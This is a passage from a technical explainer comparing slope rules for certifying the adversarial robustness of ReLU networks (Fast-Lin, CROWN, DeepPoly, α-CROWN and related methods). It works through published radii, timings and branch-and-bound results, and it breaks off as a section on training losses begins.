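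An average can also hide losses on individual images. Suppose Fast-Lin certifies a radius of 0.001 on one image and 0.010 on another, while CROWN certifies 0.0009 and 0.0125. CROWN's average is 22% higher, even though it did worse on the first image. Images with large radii dominate the average, and the published tables do not report how many images each method won on. The hand-worked networks prove that such losses are possible, and these averages do not rule them out.

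Since both methods give valid certificates, a user who cares about one particular image can run both and keep the larger radius.

### How far both radii fall short

On the CIFAR 7×[1024] network, the best attack succeeds at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.0218, about 16 times Fast-Lin's certified radius and 13 times CROWN's. Switching from Fast-Lin to CROWN closes less than 2% of the gap between the certified radius and the attack distance.

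The radii are also small in absolute terms. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for these datasets, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Both average radii are less than half a step, so at the average radius neither certificate covers any other 8-bit image.

On the MNIST networks, the attack's average distance is 0.129 with two layers, 0.148 with three and 0.130 with four, so by this measure the deeper networks are about as hard to fool as the shallow one. But from two layers to four, Fast-Lin's radius falls by a factor of 3.7 and CROWN's by a factor of 3.4. Unless the attack misses much closer adversarial examples on the deepest network, the radii shrink mostly because the bounds become looser, and the area rule recovers only a little of the loss.

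Measuring how much of the gap is due to the certificate requires r0 itself. Weng and colleagues computed it with Reluplex for two toy MNIST networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer. They also computed the highest bound that any choice of lower slopes could reach, using a layer-by-layer linear programming method they call LP-Full. The averages below are for ℓ∞.

| Network | Rival class | Fast-Lin | LP-Full | Exact r0 | Attack |
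|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×[20] | runner-up | 0.0191 | 0.0197 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 |
| 2×[20] | random | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 2×[20] | least likely | 0.0448 | 0.0462 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 |
| 3×[20] | runner-up | 0.0158 | 0.0171 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 |
| 3×[20] | random | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 3×[20] | least likely | 0.0304 | 0.0326 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 |

On the 2×[20] network, the best possible slopes would raise Fast-Lin's average radius by about 3%, while the exact distortion is 2.2 to 2.6 times Fast-Lin's radius. On 3×[20], the best slopes would add 7–8%, and the exact distortion is 2.7 to 3.4 times as large. Nearly all of the shortfall on these networks therefore comes from relaxing each neuron separately, which no choice of slopes can fix. CROWN can improve on Fast-Lin by at most these percentages here, and Zhang and colleagues find that its advantage is smaller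 on small networks than on large ones.

The attack finds distortions only 4–19% above r0, so on the toy networks it estimates r0 well, while the certificate is a poor estimate. The 13-fold gap on the CIFAR network may also be due mostly to a loose certificate, but no one could check this because Reluplex was too slow to run on any network in the first table. Even on 3×[20], Reluplex needed between 5 and 13 hours per image, compared with about 6 milliseconds for Fast-Lin.

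### How much of the available gain the area rule takes

Weng and colleagues also ran a less compute-intensive linear-programming baseline, which uses Fast-Lin's intervals for the hidden neurons and solves a linear programme only for the output. It finished on the MNIST networks with two and three layers of weights. CROWN was later tested on the same networks and images, so the results can be compared directly, although neither paper presents them together. The results are again ℓ∞ averages.

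| Network | Rival class | Fast-Lin | CROWN | LP with Fast-Lin's intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[1024] | runner-up | 0.02256 | 0.02467 | 0.02493 |
| MNIST 2×[1024] | random | 0.03083 | 0.03353 | 0.03386 |
| MNIST 2×[1024] | least likely | 0.03854 | 0.04221 | 0.04281 |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | runner-up | 0.01830 | 0.02114 | 0.02013 |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | random | 0.02216 | 0.02576 | 0.02428 |
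| MNIST 3×[1024] | least likely | 0.02432 | 0.02835 | 0.02665 |

The 2×[1024] network has one hidden layer, whose intervals are exact whatever the slopes, so the linear programme gives the best radius that any lower slopes could achieve. CROWN's radius is only 1.0–1.4% smaller. Its area rule achieves 86–89% of the possible improvement over tied slopes, even though it chooses each neuron's slope separately and without using the margin.

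With two hidden layers the order changes, and CROWN beats the linear programme by 5–6%. No choice of slopes can beat the LP bound when both methods use the same intervals, so CROWN must have started its final pass from narrower hidden intervals, at least for some neurons on some images. Some of its gain on this network therefore comes from the intervals, as in the hand-worked network A. CROWN was also much faster, taking about 1.4 seconds per image for the random rival, compared with 53 seconds for the linear programme on a different machine.

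(The comparison keeps to ℓ∞ for a reason. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the two linear-programming baselines disagree even on 2×[20], where exact first-layer intervals ought to make them identical. Those runs may have included constraints that the paper's description leaves out.)

Fast-Lip, a second fast method from the Fast-Lin paper, certifies larger radii than CROWN in some settings. It limits how steeply the margin can change anywhere in the ball and divides the margin at x0 by that limit. On MNIST 2×[1024] under ℓ1 with a random rival, Fast-Lip certifies an average radius of 5.10, compared with 4.18 for CROWN and 3.88 for Fast-Lin. The advantage disappears with depth. On CIFAR 7×[1024], Fast-Lip's ℓ1 radius is 0.09 and CROWN's is 1.09.

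### What the area rule costs in time

Zhang and colleagues timed both methods on one processor with one thread for the matrix arithmetic. They write that CROWN's computation time "increased by less than 2X over Fast-Lin". That holds for the CIFAR networks but not for all of the MNIST ones. These are average seconds per image for a random rival:

| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
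| MNIST 4×[1024] | ℓ1 | 1.80 | 3.54 | 2.0 |
| MNIST 4×[1024] | ℓ2 | 1.78 | 3.79 | 2.1 |
| MNIST 4×[1024] | ℓ∞ | 1.53 | 3.57 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR 7×[1024] | ℓ1 | 13.21 | 22.43 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR 7×[1024] | ℓ2 | 12.57 | 21.82 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR 7×[1024] | ℓ∞ | 8.98 | 16.66 | 1.9 |

The count of matrix products predicts that CROWN will be slower than Fast-Lin by a factor of about two. This slowdown disappears on MNIST 2×[1024], where CROWN is slightly faster in every setting (for example, 166 milliseconds against 176). That network has only one hidden layer, so there are no hidden intervals left to compute by backward passes and the extra matrix products never arise.

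Runtimes from different papers should not be combined in one ratio. Weng and colleagues measured 2.25 seconds for Fast-Lin on MNIST 4×[1024] under ℓ∞ on their own machine. Dividing CROWN's 3.57 seconds by that number would give 1.6, which understates how much slower CROWN is than Fast-Lin.

On the CIFAR networks, CROWN's doubled running time adds tens of seconds at most, and its certified radius is about a quarter larger than Fast-Lin's. The alternative, linear programming, could not handle these networks at all.

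### Proofs counted at a fixed perturbation size

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, from a group at ETH Zurich, makes a similar comparison between the group's own verifiers, DeepZ (tied slopes) and DeepPoly (area rule). It fixes ε instead of searching for a radius. For the correctly classified images among the first 100 test images of each dataset, it reports the share that each verifier proves robust under ℓ∞.

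One experiment in that paper compared Fast-Lin with DeepZ on a small MNIST network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, using six values of ε from 0.005 to 0.03. The two methods proved exactly the same share of properties at each value, as their theoretical equivalence requires. DeepPoly proved more. DeepZ can therefore stand in for Fast-Lin in the paper's other experiments, which is useful because Fast-Lin's own code does not handle convolutional networks.

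On larger fully connected networks, the area rule wins by a wide and rather steady margin:

| Network | Hidden layers | Neurons | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, medium | 9 | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, big | 4 | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 6 | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 9 | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, big | 7 | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

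Differences of 20 to 23 percentage points may describe the same improvement as a 20% gain in radius, though they look larger. The score at a given ε is the share of images whose certified radius is at least ε. If the area rule made every radius 1.25 times as large, DeepPoly's score at 0.01 would equal DeepZ's score at 0.008. The two verifiers' scores at 0.01 would then differ a lot if many images had DeepZ radii between 0.008 and 0.01. The size of the difference depends on the ε at which it is measured. At a very small ε both verifiers certify nearly every image, and at a large one almost none, so the same gain in radius barely changes the scores.

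The DeepPoly experiments also provide evidence about the hidden layers, which the CROWN tables do not. On the small and medium MNIST networks, the average share of neurons whose computed interval contains zero in its interior was lower for DeepPoly than for DeepZ at every ε. The area rule thus left fewer neurons to approximate, which fits the inference from the linear-programming comparison above. The results do not show how much of DeepPoly's advantage comes from this reduction and how much from better lines in the final pass.

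The largest differences in the paper are on networks with activation functions other than ReLU. On a tanh network at ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proves 94% of properties and DeepZ proves 1%. That result doesn't involve the ReLU area rule, so it isn't evidence for the rule.

The timing results differ from those in the CROWN paper. DeepPoly is faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks, by up to 4 times on the medium MNIST network and up to 7 times on the small CIFAR one. It is slower on convolutional networks, taking 50 seconds against DeepZ's 5 on one MNIST network and 322 against 39 on one CIFAR-10 network. Singh and colleagues partly explain this by noting that DeepZ adds one error symbol for every unstable neuron, so its work grows with ε, but that it exploits the many zero weights in convolutional layers better than DeepPoly does. The factor of about two between CROWN's and Fast-Lin's running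 times is therefore specific to two similar programs that both work backwards through the network, not a general slowdown from untying the slopes.

### Convolutional networks and the question of depth

A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in an image. It is still a linear layer, so both slope rules apply unchanged. *CNN-Cert* (2018) extends CROWN's approach to convolutional networks and compares adaptive slopes with Fast-Lin on five of them, each converted to an equivalent fully connected network so that Fast-Lin could run on it. The paper covers more kinds of network, but it shares authors with both Fast-Lin and CROWN, so it is not an independent check. The radii below are averages for the ℓ∞ norm, while the gains cover all three norms.

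| Network | Fast-Lin | Adaptive slopes | Gain, three norms | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers, 5 filters | 0.0406 | 0.0491 | 21–23% | 0.1488 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 20 filters | 0.0291 | 0.0340 | 17–21% | 0.1494 |
| MNIST, 5 layers, 5 filters | 0.0248 | 0.0305 | 23–25% | 0.1041 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers, 10 filters | 0.0037 | 0.0042 | 14–18% | 0.0172 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers, 5 filters | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 17–20% | 0.0229 |

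The gains are between 14% and 25%, similar to those on fully connected networks. Some are imprecise because the radii are small and given to only two significant digits. Radii of 0.0037 and 0.0042, for example, are compatible with any gain from about 11% to 16%, so a difference of one or two percentage points between CIFAR networks is not meaningful.

The attack succeeds at about 3 times the larger certified radius on the first MNIST network and at 4 to 5.5 times on the CIFAR networks. Under ℓ1 the gap is much larger. On the seven-layer CIFAR network, the certified ℓ1 radius rises from 0.084 to 0.101, but the attack succeeds at 12.5, more than 120 times the larger radius.

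On the first network, the adaptive slopes also beat a linear-programming baseline by 8% in each norm. Under ℓ∞ they took 2.3 seconds, compared with 853 for the baseline. The same pattern appeared on MNIST 3×[1024], presumably for the same reason: a linear programme that starts from wider hidden intervals can give looser bounds than a faster method that starts from narrower ones.

*CNN-Cert* is also faster than Fast-Lin, by a factor of 3.9 on that network under ℓ∞. The speedup comes from computing convolutions directly, without the large, mostly zero weight matrices that Fast-Lin needs, and not from the slope rule. Much of it disappears when Fast-Lin uses sparse matrices, which skip the zeros.

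It is hard to tell from these networks how much depth contributes to the gain. In the CROWN paper, the gain rises from 9% with two layers to about 26% with seven, and the hand-worked examples show how an early advantage can grow from layer to layer. But the two-layer network classifies MNIST and the seven-layer one classifies CIFAR-10, and the width changes in between. With the dataset and width fixed, the gain still rises with depth, from 9% to 16% to 21% on the three MNIST networks and from 25% to 27% on the two CIFAR networks with 2,048 neurons per layer. Each of those figures comes from a single trained network, however, and training settings may differ too, because Weng and colleagues chose each network separately from a grid of learning rates and weight penalties, by its accuracy on validation images.

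The deepest convolutional network shows a smaller gain than any of the MNIST networks with five filters. Adding a layer to the five-filter MNIST network raises the gain by a point or two, and going from 5 to 20 filters at the same depth lowers it. In fully connected networks with one hidden layer, greater width seems to raise the gain. The best slopes could add only about 3% at 20 neurons, while CROWN added 9% at 1,024. Depth probably matters, but these experiments cannot separate its effect from those of width, architecture, dataset and training. Training many networks at each depth with everything else held fixed would isolate it.

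### Networks trained to resist attack

Most of the networks so far came from ordinary training, which optimizes for accuracy alone. Networks that people want to certify have usually had special training, and on those the two rules give much closer results.

The ETH group tested several convolutional networks trained with DiffAI, a method that builds a zonotope-like calculation into training so that the network becomes easier to verify:

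| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| MNIST, 88,500 neurons | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 neurons | 0.006 | 50% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 neurons | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

At ε = 0.2, DeepZ, which uses tied slopes, proves robustness for one percentage point more of the images than DeepPoly, so it found a proof on at least one image where DeepPoly did not. The averages in the CROWN paper could not reveal such a case. On a smaller DiffAI network for MNIST, DeepZ proves slightly more than DeepPoly at every tested ε up to 0.10, but at 0.12 it proves 53% and DeepPoly 70%. The order also reverses on a small CIFAR-10 network, between 0.008 and 0.012. The DeepPoly paper's own figures therefore show that its statement that DeepPoly is "always more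 precise" on its benchmarks is too strong.

Tied slopes may catch up here because DiffAI trains the network against zonotope-type bounds, so the trained network suits them. At larger ε, outside the range used in training, the area rule regains its usual advantage. Another, simpler possibility is that such networks have few unstable neurons at small ε, so neither rule loses much precision.

*SoK* (2020), a survey that runs more than 20 certification approaches in one toolbox, finds that a network trained for one kind of verification often looks fragile under another. On networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which uses CROWN's bounds and interval arithmetic during training, CROWN and interval arithmetic certify a high share of images while the other methods fail. The survey's main findings compare families of methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the slope rule. Exact methods do best on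 small networks, but on larger ones they are too slow and most alternatives certify almost nothing, so linear relaxations, the family that includes Fast-Lin and CROWN, usually do best. Their bounds are still loose compared with what attacks achieve.

Adversarial training also increases the certified radius much more than changing the slope rule does. Weng and colleagues retrained two of their MNIST architectures on adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 0.3. For a randomly chosen rival class, Fast-Lin's average ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.022 to 0.173 on the three-layer network and from 0.008 to 0.112 on the four-layer network, making it about 8 and 14 times as large. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on the first and half a point on the second. On the same networks without adversarial training, replacing tied slopes with the area rule increased the radius by 16% and 21%.

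## Experiments that search for the best slopes

Tied slopes and the area rule each pick one slope between 0 and 1 for each neuron. For given pre-activation intervals, the best slopes in that range attain the LP bound. Computing the LP bound on trained networks therefore shows how much a numerical search over slopes could at most improve on a fixed rule.

### The largest radius that any slopes can certify

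Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years on this question, enough to keep 1,000 processors busy for eight days. The highest bound requires linear programmes for the limits of every hidden neuron as well as for the margin, and the whole study needed about 100 million of them. For ten MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the largest ℓ∞ radius that each of three methods could certify:

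- tied slopes throughout, which is Wong and Kolter's bound and also Fast-Lin's;
- a linear programme for the margin only, with hidden intervals from tied slopes;
- linear programmes at every layer, which no choice of slopes can beat.

The table gives average radii for some of their networks. "Certified" training means training that directly raises Wong and Kolter's bound.

| Network | Training | Tied slopes | LP, margin only | LP, every layer | Attack |
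|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 100 | ordinary | 0.0142 | 0.0151 | 0.0158 | 0.0281 |
| MNIST, 9 hidden layers of 500 | ordinary | 0.0126 | 0.0133 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 |
| MNIST, 9 hidden layers of 500 | adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 |
| MNIST, 4 convolutional layers | ordinary | 0.0061 | 0.0064 | 0.0088 | 0.0433 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | certified | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 |
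| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | ordinary | 0.0075 | 0.0079 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | certified | 0.0673 | 0.0723 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 |

On the MNIST networks with ordinary training, linear programmes at every layer raised the average radius by 12–43% over tied slopes. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 8–22%, regardless of the training method. The area rule alone would have produced part of these gains, since it beat tied slopes by similar percentages on other networks.

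Most of the gain on deep networks comes from tightening the intervals at the hidden layers. On the MNIST network with four convolutional layers, solving a linear programme just for the margin increases the radius by 5%, while solving linear programmes at every layer increases it by 43%. On the network with nine hidden layers and ordinary training, the increases are 5% and 33%. A search that improves only the final pass would therefore miss most of the gain from better slopes.

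Even the best possible slopes leave a large gap between the highest certified radius and the radius at which the attack succeeds. For the median image, the attack succeeded at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, about 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10, and less than 1.5 times on MNIST networks with certified training.

The radii are rough because they come from only ten images, and the search for the linear-programming radii stopped once it was within 5% of the tied-slope radius. Several of the reported gains are exactly 5%, so differences of that size mean little.

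The distance found by an attack is only an upper bound on r0, so a weak attack could account for part of the gap. A second experiment checks this with an exact solver, run for up to an hour per image on small MNIST networks. It measures the share of test images that are misclassified or lack a certificate at a fixed ε. For the normally trained network with two hidden layers, at ε = 0.02, this share was 35.1% with tied slopes and 26.4% with linear programmes at every layer. The exact solver showed that the network is misclassifying or not robust on between 10.2% and 13.5% of the images. Better slopes could therefore certify another 8.7% of the images. On at least a further 12.9%, the network is robust but no choice of slopes can prove it.

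With certified training, the best slopes can instead close nearly the whole gap between tied slopes and exact verification. On a network of the same shape trained and tested at ε = 0.3, tied slopes left 66.9% of images without a certificate and linear programmes left 60.2%, while an exact method would leave 59.9%. However, the network misclassifies 39% of unperturbed images, so it has little practical use.

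### A separate search for every neuron

Linear programming is too slow for routine use, so several groups have used gradient methods instead. An early example is FROWN, the optimiser from *Fastened CROWN*. It drops CROWN's self-consistency and searches for new slopes each time it computes a neuron's upper or lower bound. For ReLU, it keeps the chord as the upper line and varies each lower slope between 0 and 1.

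FROWN would match the bounds from linear programmes solved at every layer if it found the best slopes for every target. The paper reports results for both methods, and the difference between them shows how much FROWN's gradient search missed. The results below are average ℓ∞ radii for ReLU networks, with times per image on one processor. The first two networks diagnose faults in electric motors.

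| Network | CROWN | FROWN | FROWN's gain | LP's gain | FROWN's time | LP's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors 4×[20] | 0.2019 | 0.2247 | 11% | 12% | 0.35 s | 0.96 s |
| Motors 12×[20] | 0.1996 | 0.2496 | 25% | 37% | 4.4 s | 9.5 s |
| MNIST 5×[20] | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 7% | 10% | 1.3 s | 12 s |
| MNIST 20×[20] | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 31% | 34% | 43 s | 199 s |
| MNIST 5×[100] | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 6% | 7% | 10 s | 446 s |
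| MNIST 7×[100] | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | 7% | no result | 45 s | over 10,000 s |

FROWN is faster than linear programming on every network in the table. On the networks where both methods finished, FROWN achieves about two thirds of linear programming's gain on the 12-layer motor network and MNIST 5×[20], and about nine tenths on the other three. The gain is largest on the deepest networks, which fits the evidence that hidden intervals matter most there. The paper's largest gain on a ReLU network is 35%, under ℓ2 on MNIST 20×[20]. The gains of up to 93% that it highlights are on sigmoid networks, where both bounding lines can be adjusted.

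On wide CIFAR-10 networks the area rule was harder to improve on. With 2,048 neurons per layer, FROWN's ℓ∞ gain was 4% with four layers, 1% with six and 9% with eight. Searching separately for each of thousands of neurons takes too long at this width, so FROWN optimised them in groups, which loosens the bounds somewhat. Linear programming could not run on these networks, so nobody knows how much more the best slopes would have added.

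Two of the paper's ℓ2 results look impossible. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, FROWN's average radius is 0.6% below CROWN's, but a search that starts from CROWN's slopes and keeps the best bound cannot give a smaller radius on the same images. On MNIST 5×[20], FROWN's average radius is 2% above the linear programme's, but no choice of slopes can give a larger radius than solving linear programmes at every layer. The paper attributes similar discrepancies to random differences between image samples and to a solver that did not always converge. Differences of one or two percent in its tables could therefore come from these sources alone.

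### Gradient steps on the certified bound

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, described the search that most current tools use, now called α-CROWN. The letter α stands for the lower slopes, one for each unstable neuron. As LeCates and Wu implement it in Luna, their verifier, the search works as follows:

1. Run CROWN with the area rule and record each unstable neuron's slope, 0 or 1, as its starting value.
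2. Compute the lower bound on the margin with the current slopes, and its gradient with respect to every slope.
3. Move each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound.
4. Reset any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. This is the "projection" in projected gradient descent.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of iterations.

Standard machine-learning software can compute the gradient of the bound with respect to the slopes, because the calculation consists of matrix products, slopes and norms. In a network with one hidden layer, if a neuron has a positive weight in the margin, the derivative of the bound with respect to its slope is that weight times the neuron's pre-activation at the bound's worst input, which the area rule ignores.

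The network ReLU(x − 1) − 2x + 3, on which CROWN lost to Fast-Lin, gives a short example. At ε = 1.8, the worst input is x = 1.8, the pre-activation there is 0.8, and the bound for slope a is 0.8a − 0.6. With a step size of 0.5, each step adds 0.4 to the slope:

| Step | Lower slope | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (area rule) | 0 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 (reset from 1.2) | 0.20 |

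The second step already certifies the radius 1.8, and the third reaches the true minimum.

Every row of this table is a valid bound, and so is the result at any stage of any search, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line and valid lines always give a valid bound. The search can therefore stop as soon as the bound is positive, and a bad gradient step can loosen the bound but never make it invalid. Stopping a linear-programming solver early is less safe. Salman and colleagues note that an unfinished solution to the dual problem still gives a valid bound, but an unfinished solution to the original minimisation does not.

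A search with a fixed step size can fail to reach the best slope. For the margin ReLU(x) − x/4 + 0.2 at ε = 1, the bound is 0.2 − |a − 1/4|, which is highest at the slope a = 1/4. Starting from the area rule's slope of 1 with steps of 0.5, the search moves to 0.5 and then alternates between 0 and 0.5 forever. The bound is −0.05 at both slopes, so the certificate fails, even though a slope of 1/4 would give 0.2. LeCates and Wu reduce the step size after each iteration, which lets the search converge.

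### Improving the intervals during the search

For fixed intervals, α-CROWN can at best match the LP bound. Xu and colleagues found that it could still beat the linear programmes that verifiers normally solve, because it also changes the intervals.

In a linear programme, l and u must be fixed numbers. The chord's slope is u/(u − l), so if l and u were variables, the constraints would multiply variables together and the problem would no longer be linear. Verifiers that solve linear programmes therefore compute the intervals [l, u] first, usually with fixed slopes or interval arithmetic, and don't change them afterwards. In α-CROWN, each interval comes from its own backward pass with its own slopes. The final bound depends on the intervals, which depend on those slopes, so α-CROWN can optimise those slopes by gradient too.

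In the hand-worked network B, optimising only the final pass left the bound on y₄ at −4.95, because the second neuron's lower limit stayed at −0.1. That limit is 0.4 − 0.5a, where a is the first neuron's slope in the pass that computes this limit. Once the search brings a below 0.8, the second neuron is provably always on, and the bound on y₄ becomes exact at 0.3.

Xu and colleagues plot one such search over 200 iterations. At the start, a linear programme built on CROWN's intervals gives a much tighter bound than CROWN itself, but α-CROWN overtakes that linear programme after a few iterations. A new linear programme built on the improved intervals is slightly tighter than α-CROWN's final bound, so the search had not found the best slopes for the final pass. α-CROWN can therefore beat a linear programme that uses CROWN's intervals, but it cannot give tighter bounds than linear programmes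 solved at every layer, as in the 22-CPU-year experiment.

The search maximises only the bound on the output, so it does not directly aim to tighten any particular interval. LeCates and Wu considered rewarding tight intervals as well, but decided against it because the two goals can conflict and someone would have to tune their relative weight for every network. Luna instead reuses the tightest limits found so far. When one of these replaces a looser new limit, the gradient calculation ignores the replacement. Otherwise, the slopes behind a temporarily loose interval would have a gradient of zero and the search could never improve them.

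Luna also runs separate searches for the lower and upper bounds on an output. Both searches adjust the slopes of the lower lines, but a slope that raises the lower bound may not reduce the upper bound.

### Optimised slopes inside branch and bound

If the bound is still negative after the search, a verifier can use branch and bound, which picks an unstable neuron and bounds the margin separately with the neuron on and with it off. The neuron is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears. The verifier keeps splitting any case whose bound is still negative. The margin is positive over the whole ball if it is positive in every case.

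Earlier verifiers of this type solved a linear programme for each case. Xu and colleagues instead ran α-CROWN on a graphics processor, which handled hundreds of cases at once. They used up to 100 gradient steps for the original problem and up to 10 for each case. They tested three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs and a limit of one hour per problem. They also measured the effect of the slopes separately from that of the parallel processing. The table gives average seconds per problem.

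| Problems | Linear programming | Fixed slopes, in parallel | Optimised slopes, one split at a time | Optimised slopes, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base network, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 362 | 42 |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide network | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep network | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

When both ran in parallel, optimised slopes made verification 5 to 50 times faster than fixed slopes. Fixed slopes were slightly slower than linear programming on every set of problems, even though they ran on a graphics processor. On the deep network, linear programming exceeded the time limit on 54% of the problems, compared with 1.6% for optimised slopes.

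These factors are much larger than the gains in radius that FROWN found, though the experiments used different networks. Part of the reason is that a slightly tighter bound can succeed after fewer levels of splitting, and each level can double the number of cases. A bound that succeeds five levels earlier can therefore reduce the number of cases by a factor of 32.

Splitting also creates a problem that slopes cannot solve. Suppose two neurons both have pre-activation x, with x between −1 and 1, and the task is to show that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is never negative. In one of the four cases, the first neuron is off and the second is on, so the output is −x. A backward pass gives a lower bound of −1 because it ignores the split constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. Both neurons are already linear, so no further split can help. Xu and colleagues use this example to prove that branch and bound with backward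 passes alone can fail to settle a true property. They restore completeness by occasionally solving linear programmes, which detect contradictory cases.

The verifier α,β-CROWN includes the requirements of each case in the bound. If a case requires y ≤ 0, then βy is at most 0 for any β ≥ 0, so any lower bound on the output plus βy is also a lower bound on the output in that case. In the example, adding 1·x to −x gives 0, and the bound rises from −1 to 0. The verifier adjusts the β multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps.

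α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP, the annual international competition for neural network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2025. NeuralSAT, which uses the same library for its α-CROWN bounds, placed second in 2024 and 2025. These results show that α-CROWN works well inside strong tools, but they do not measure how much the slopes contribute, since the competitors also differ in how they split problems, search for counterexamples and use hardware.

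### Fixed and optimised slopes in 2026

Current verifiers such as Luna still use the area rule, as a default and as a starting point for the search. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the library used by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, on 11 sets of problems from VNN-COMP 2025. Both programs ran 20 iterations with the same initial step size.

On CPUs, Luna's output intervals were narrower on average for five sets of networks, equal for four and slightly wider for two. The largest difference was about 10%, on a set of networks that approximate controllers. The two programs therefore do not always find equally good slopes, even though they run the same algorithm. LeCates and Wu attribute the differences on the aircraft-collision networks to searches that end at different local optima. "Optimised" slopes are the best that one search found, and another search may find better ones.

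Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, measured the effect of the same kind of search on networks without ReLUs. Their method, SLiR, starts from the lines that minimise the area between them, a rule similar to CROWN's area rule. It then varies the slopes and moves each line up or down just enough to keep it valid. The table gives the number of images certified out of 100, before and after 20 gradient steps for each bound. GELU and Swish are smooth functions that resemble the ReLU.

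| MNIST network | α-CROWN, initial | α-CROWN, optimised | SLiR, initial | SLiR, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, fully connected | 27 | 33 | 29 | 33 |
| Tanh, fully connected | 10 | 20 | 16 | 21 |
| GELU, convolutional | 64 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| Swish, convolutional | 34 | 47 | 76 | 76 |

Optimisation helps in most rows, but the starting lines can matter more. On the GELU and Swish networks, SLiR certified more images before any optimisation than α-CROWN did after it. α-CROWN does worse on Swish partly because it has no dedicated lines for that function and builds them from simpler operations. The useful lower slopes for an unstable ReLU always run from 0 to 1, but for other functions the range can be much narrower and differs from neuron to neuron, so a poorly chosen range can spoil the search. When Kern and colleagues allowed a wider range, SLiR certified significantly fewer images.

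The search also takes far longer than a fixed rule. On four processor cores, α-CROWN took a total of 16 seconds on the sigmoid network with its initial lines and 3,185 seconds with optimisation. A user with only a few seconds per image may still prefer the fixed rule, but one who needs a proof for a difficult image would run the search.

### Methods that go beyond one neuron at a time

Chiu and colleagues attribute the error that remains with the best slopes to the box formed by a layer's separate intervals. For any weighted sum of the ReLUs, some choice of slopes in α-CROWN gives the true minimum over that box.

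Affine-image SDP-CROWN addresses this error for ℓ2 perturbations by tracking how a layer's pre-activations depend on the previous layer. It also adjusts the slope of the upper line, because the chord is the best upper line over a box but another slope can be better over a smaller region. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, and by 27% to 63.5% when combined with branch and bound.

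Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still treat one neuron at a time, but relax it together with all its inputs. For the earlier margin 1.2 − max(x₁, x₂), which equals 1.2 − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of only −0.3. Their relaxation adds the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which uses the inputs separately and not just their difference. Substituting it raises the lower bound to 1.2 − x₂ − (1 − x₂) = 0.2, the true minimum.

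A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but finding the most useful one at a given point takes time proportional to the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used this search in a fast backward method that generalises Fast-Lin and DeepPoly. The method verified more than linear programming with the triangle relaxation could.

Other methods reduce the error in different ways:

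- Multi-neuron relaxations, such as kPoly, constrain small groups of neurons jointly.
- Semidefinite programming captures interactions across a whole layer, but is too slow for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.
- Cutting-plane methods add linear inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values.
- Domain clipping shrinks the region under study by removing parts that the constraints already exclude.

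## Slope rules used in training

The experiments so far measured how much each slope rule could certify on a fixed network. An optimiser can also adjust the network's weights to raise the bound. A rule that certifies more on a given network may still be worse for training, because training with another rule may produce a network on which a verifier can certify more. Comparing the rules for training therefore requires separate experiments.

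### A loss computed from the bound

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

ln(1 + Σ exp(−g_j)),

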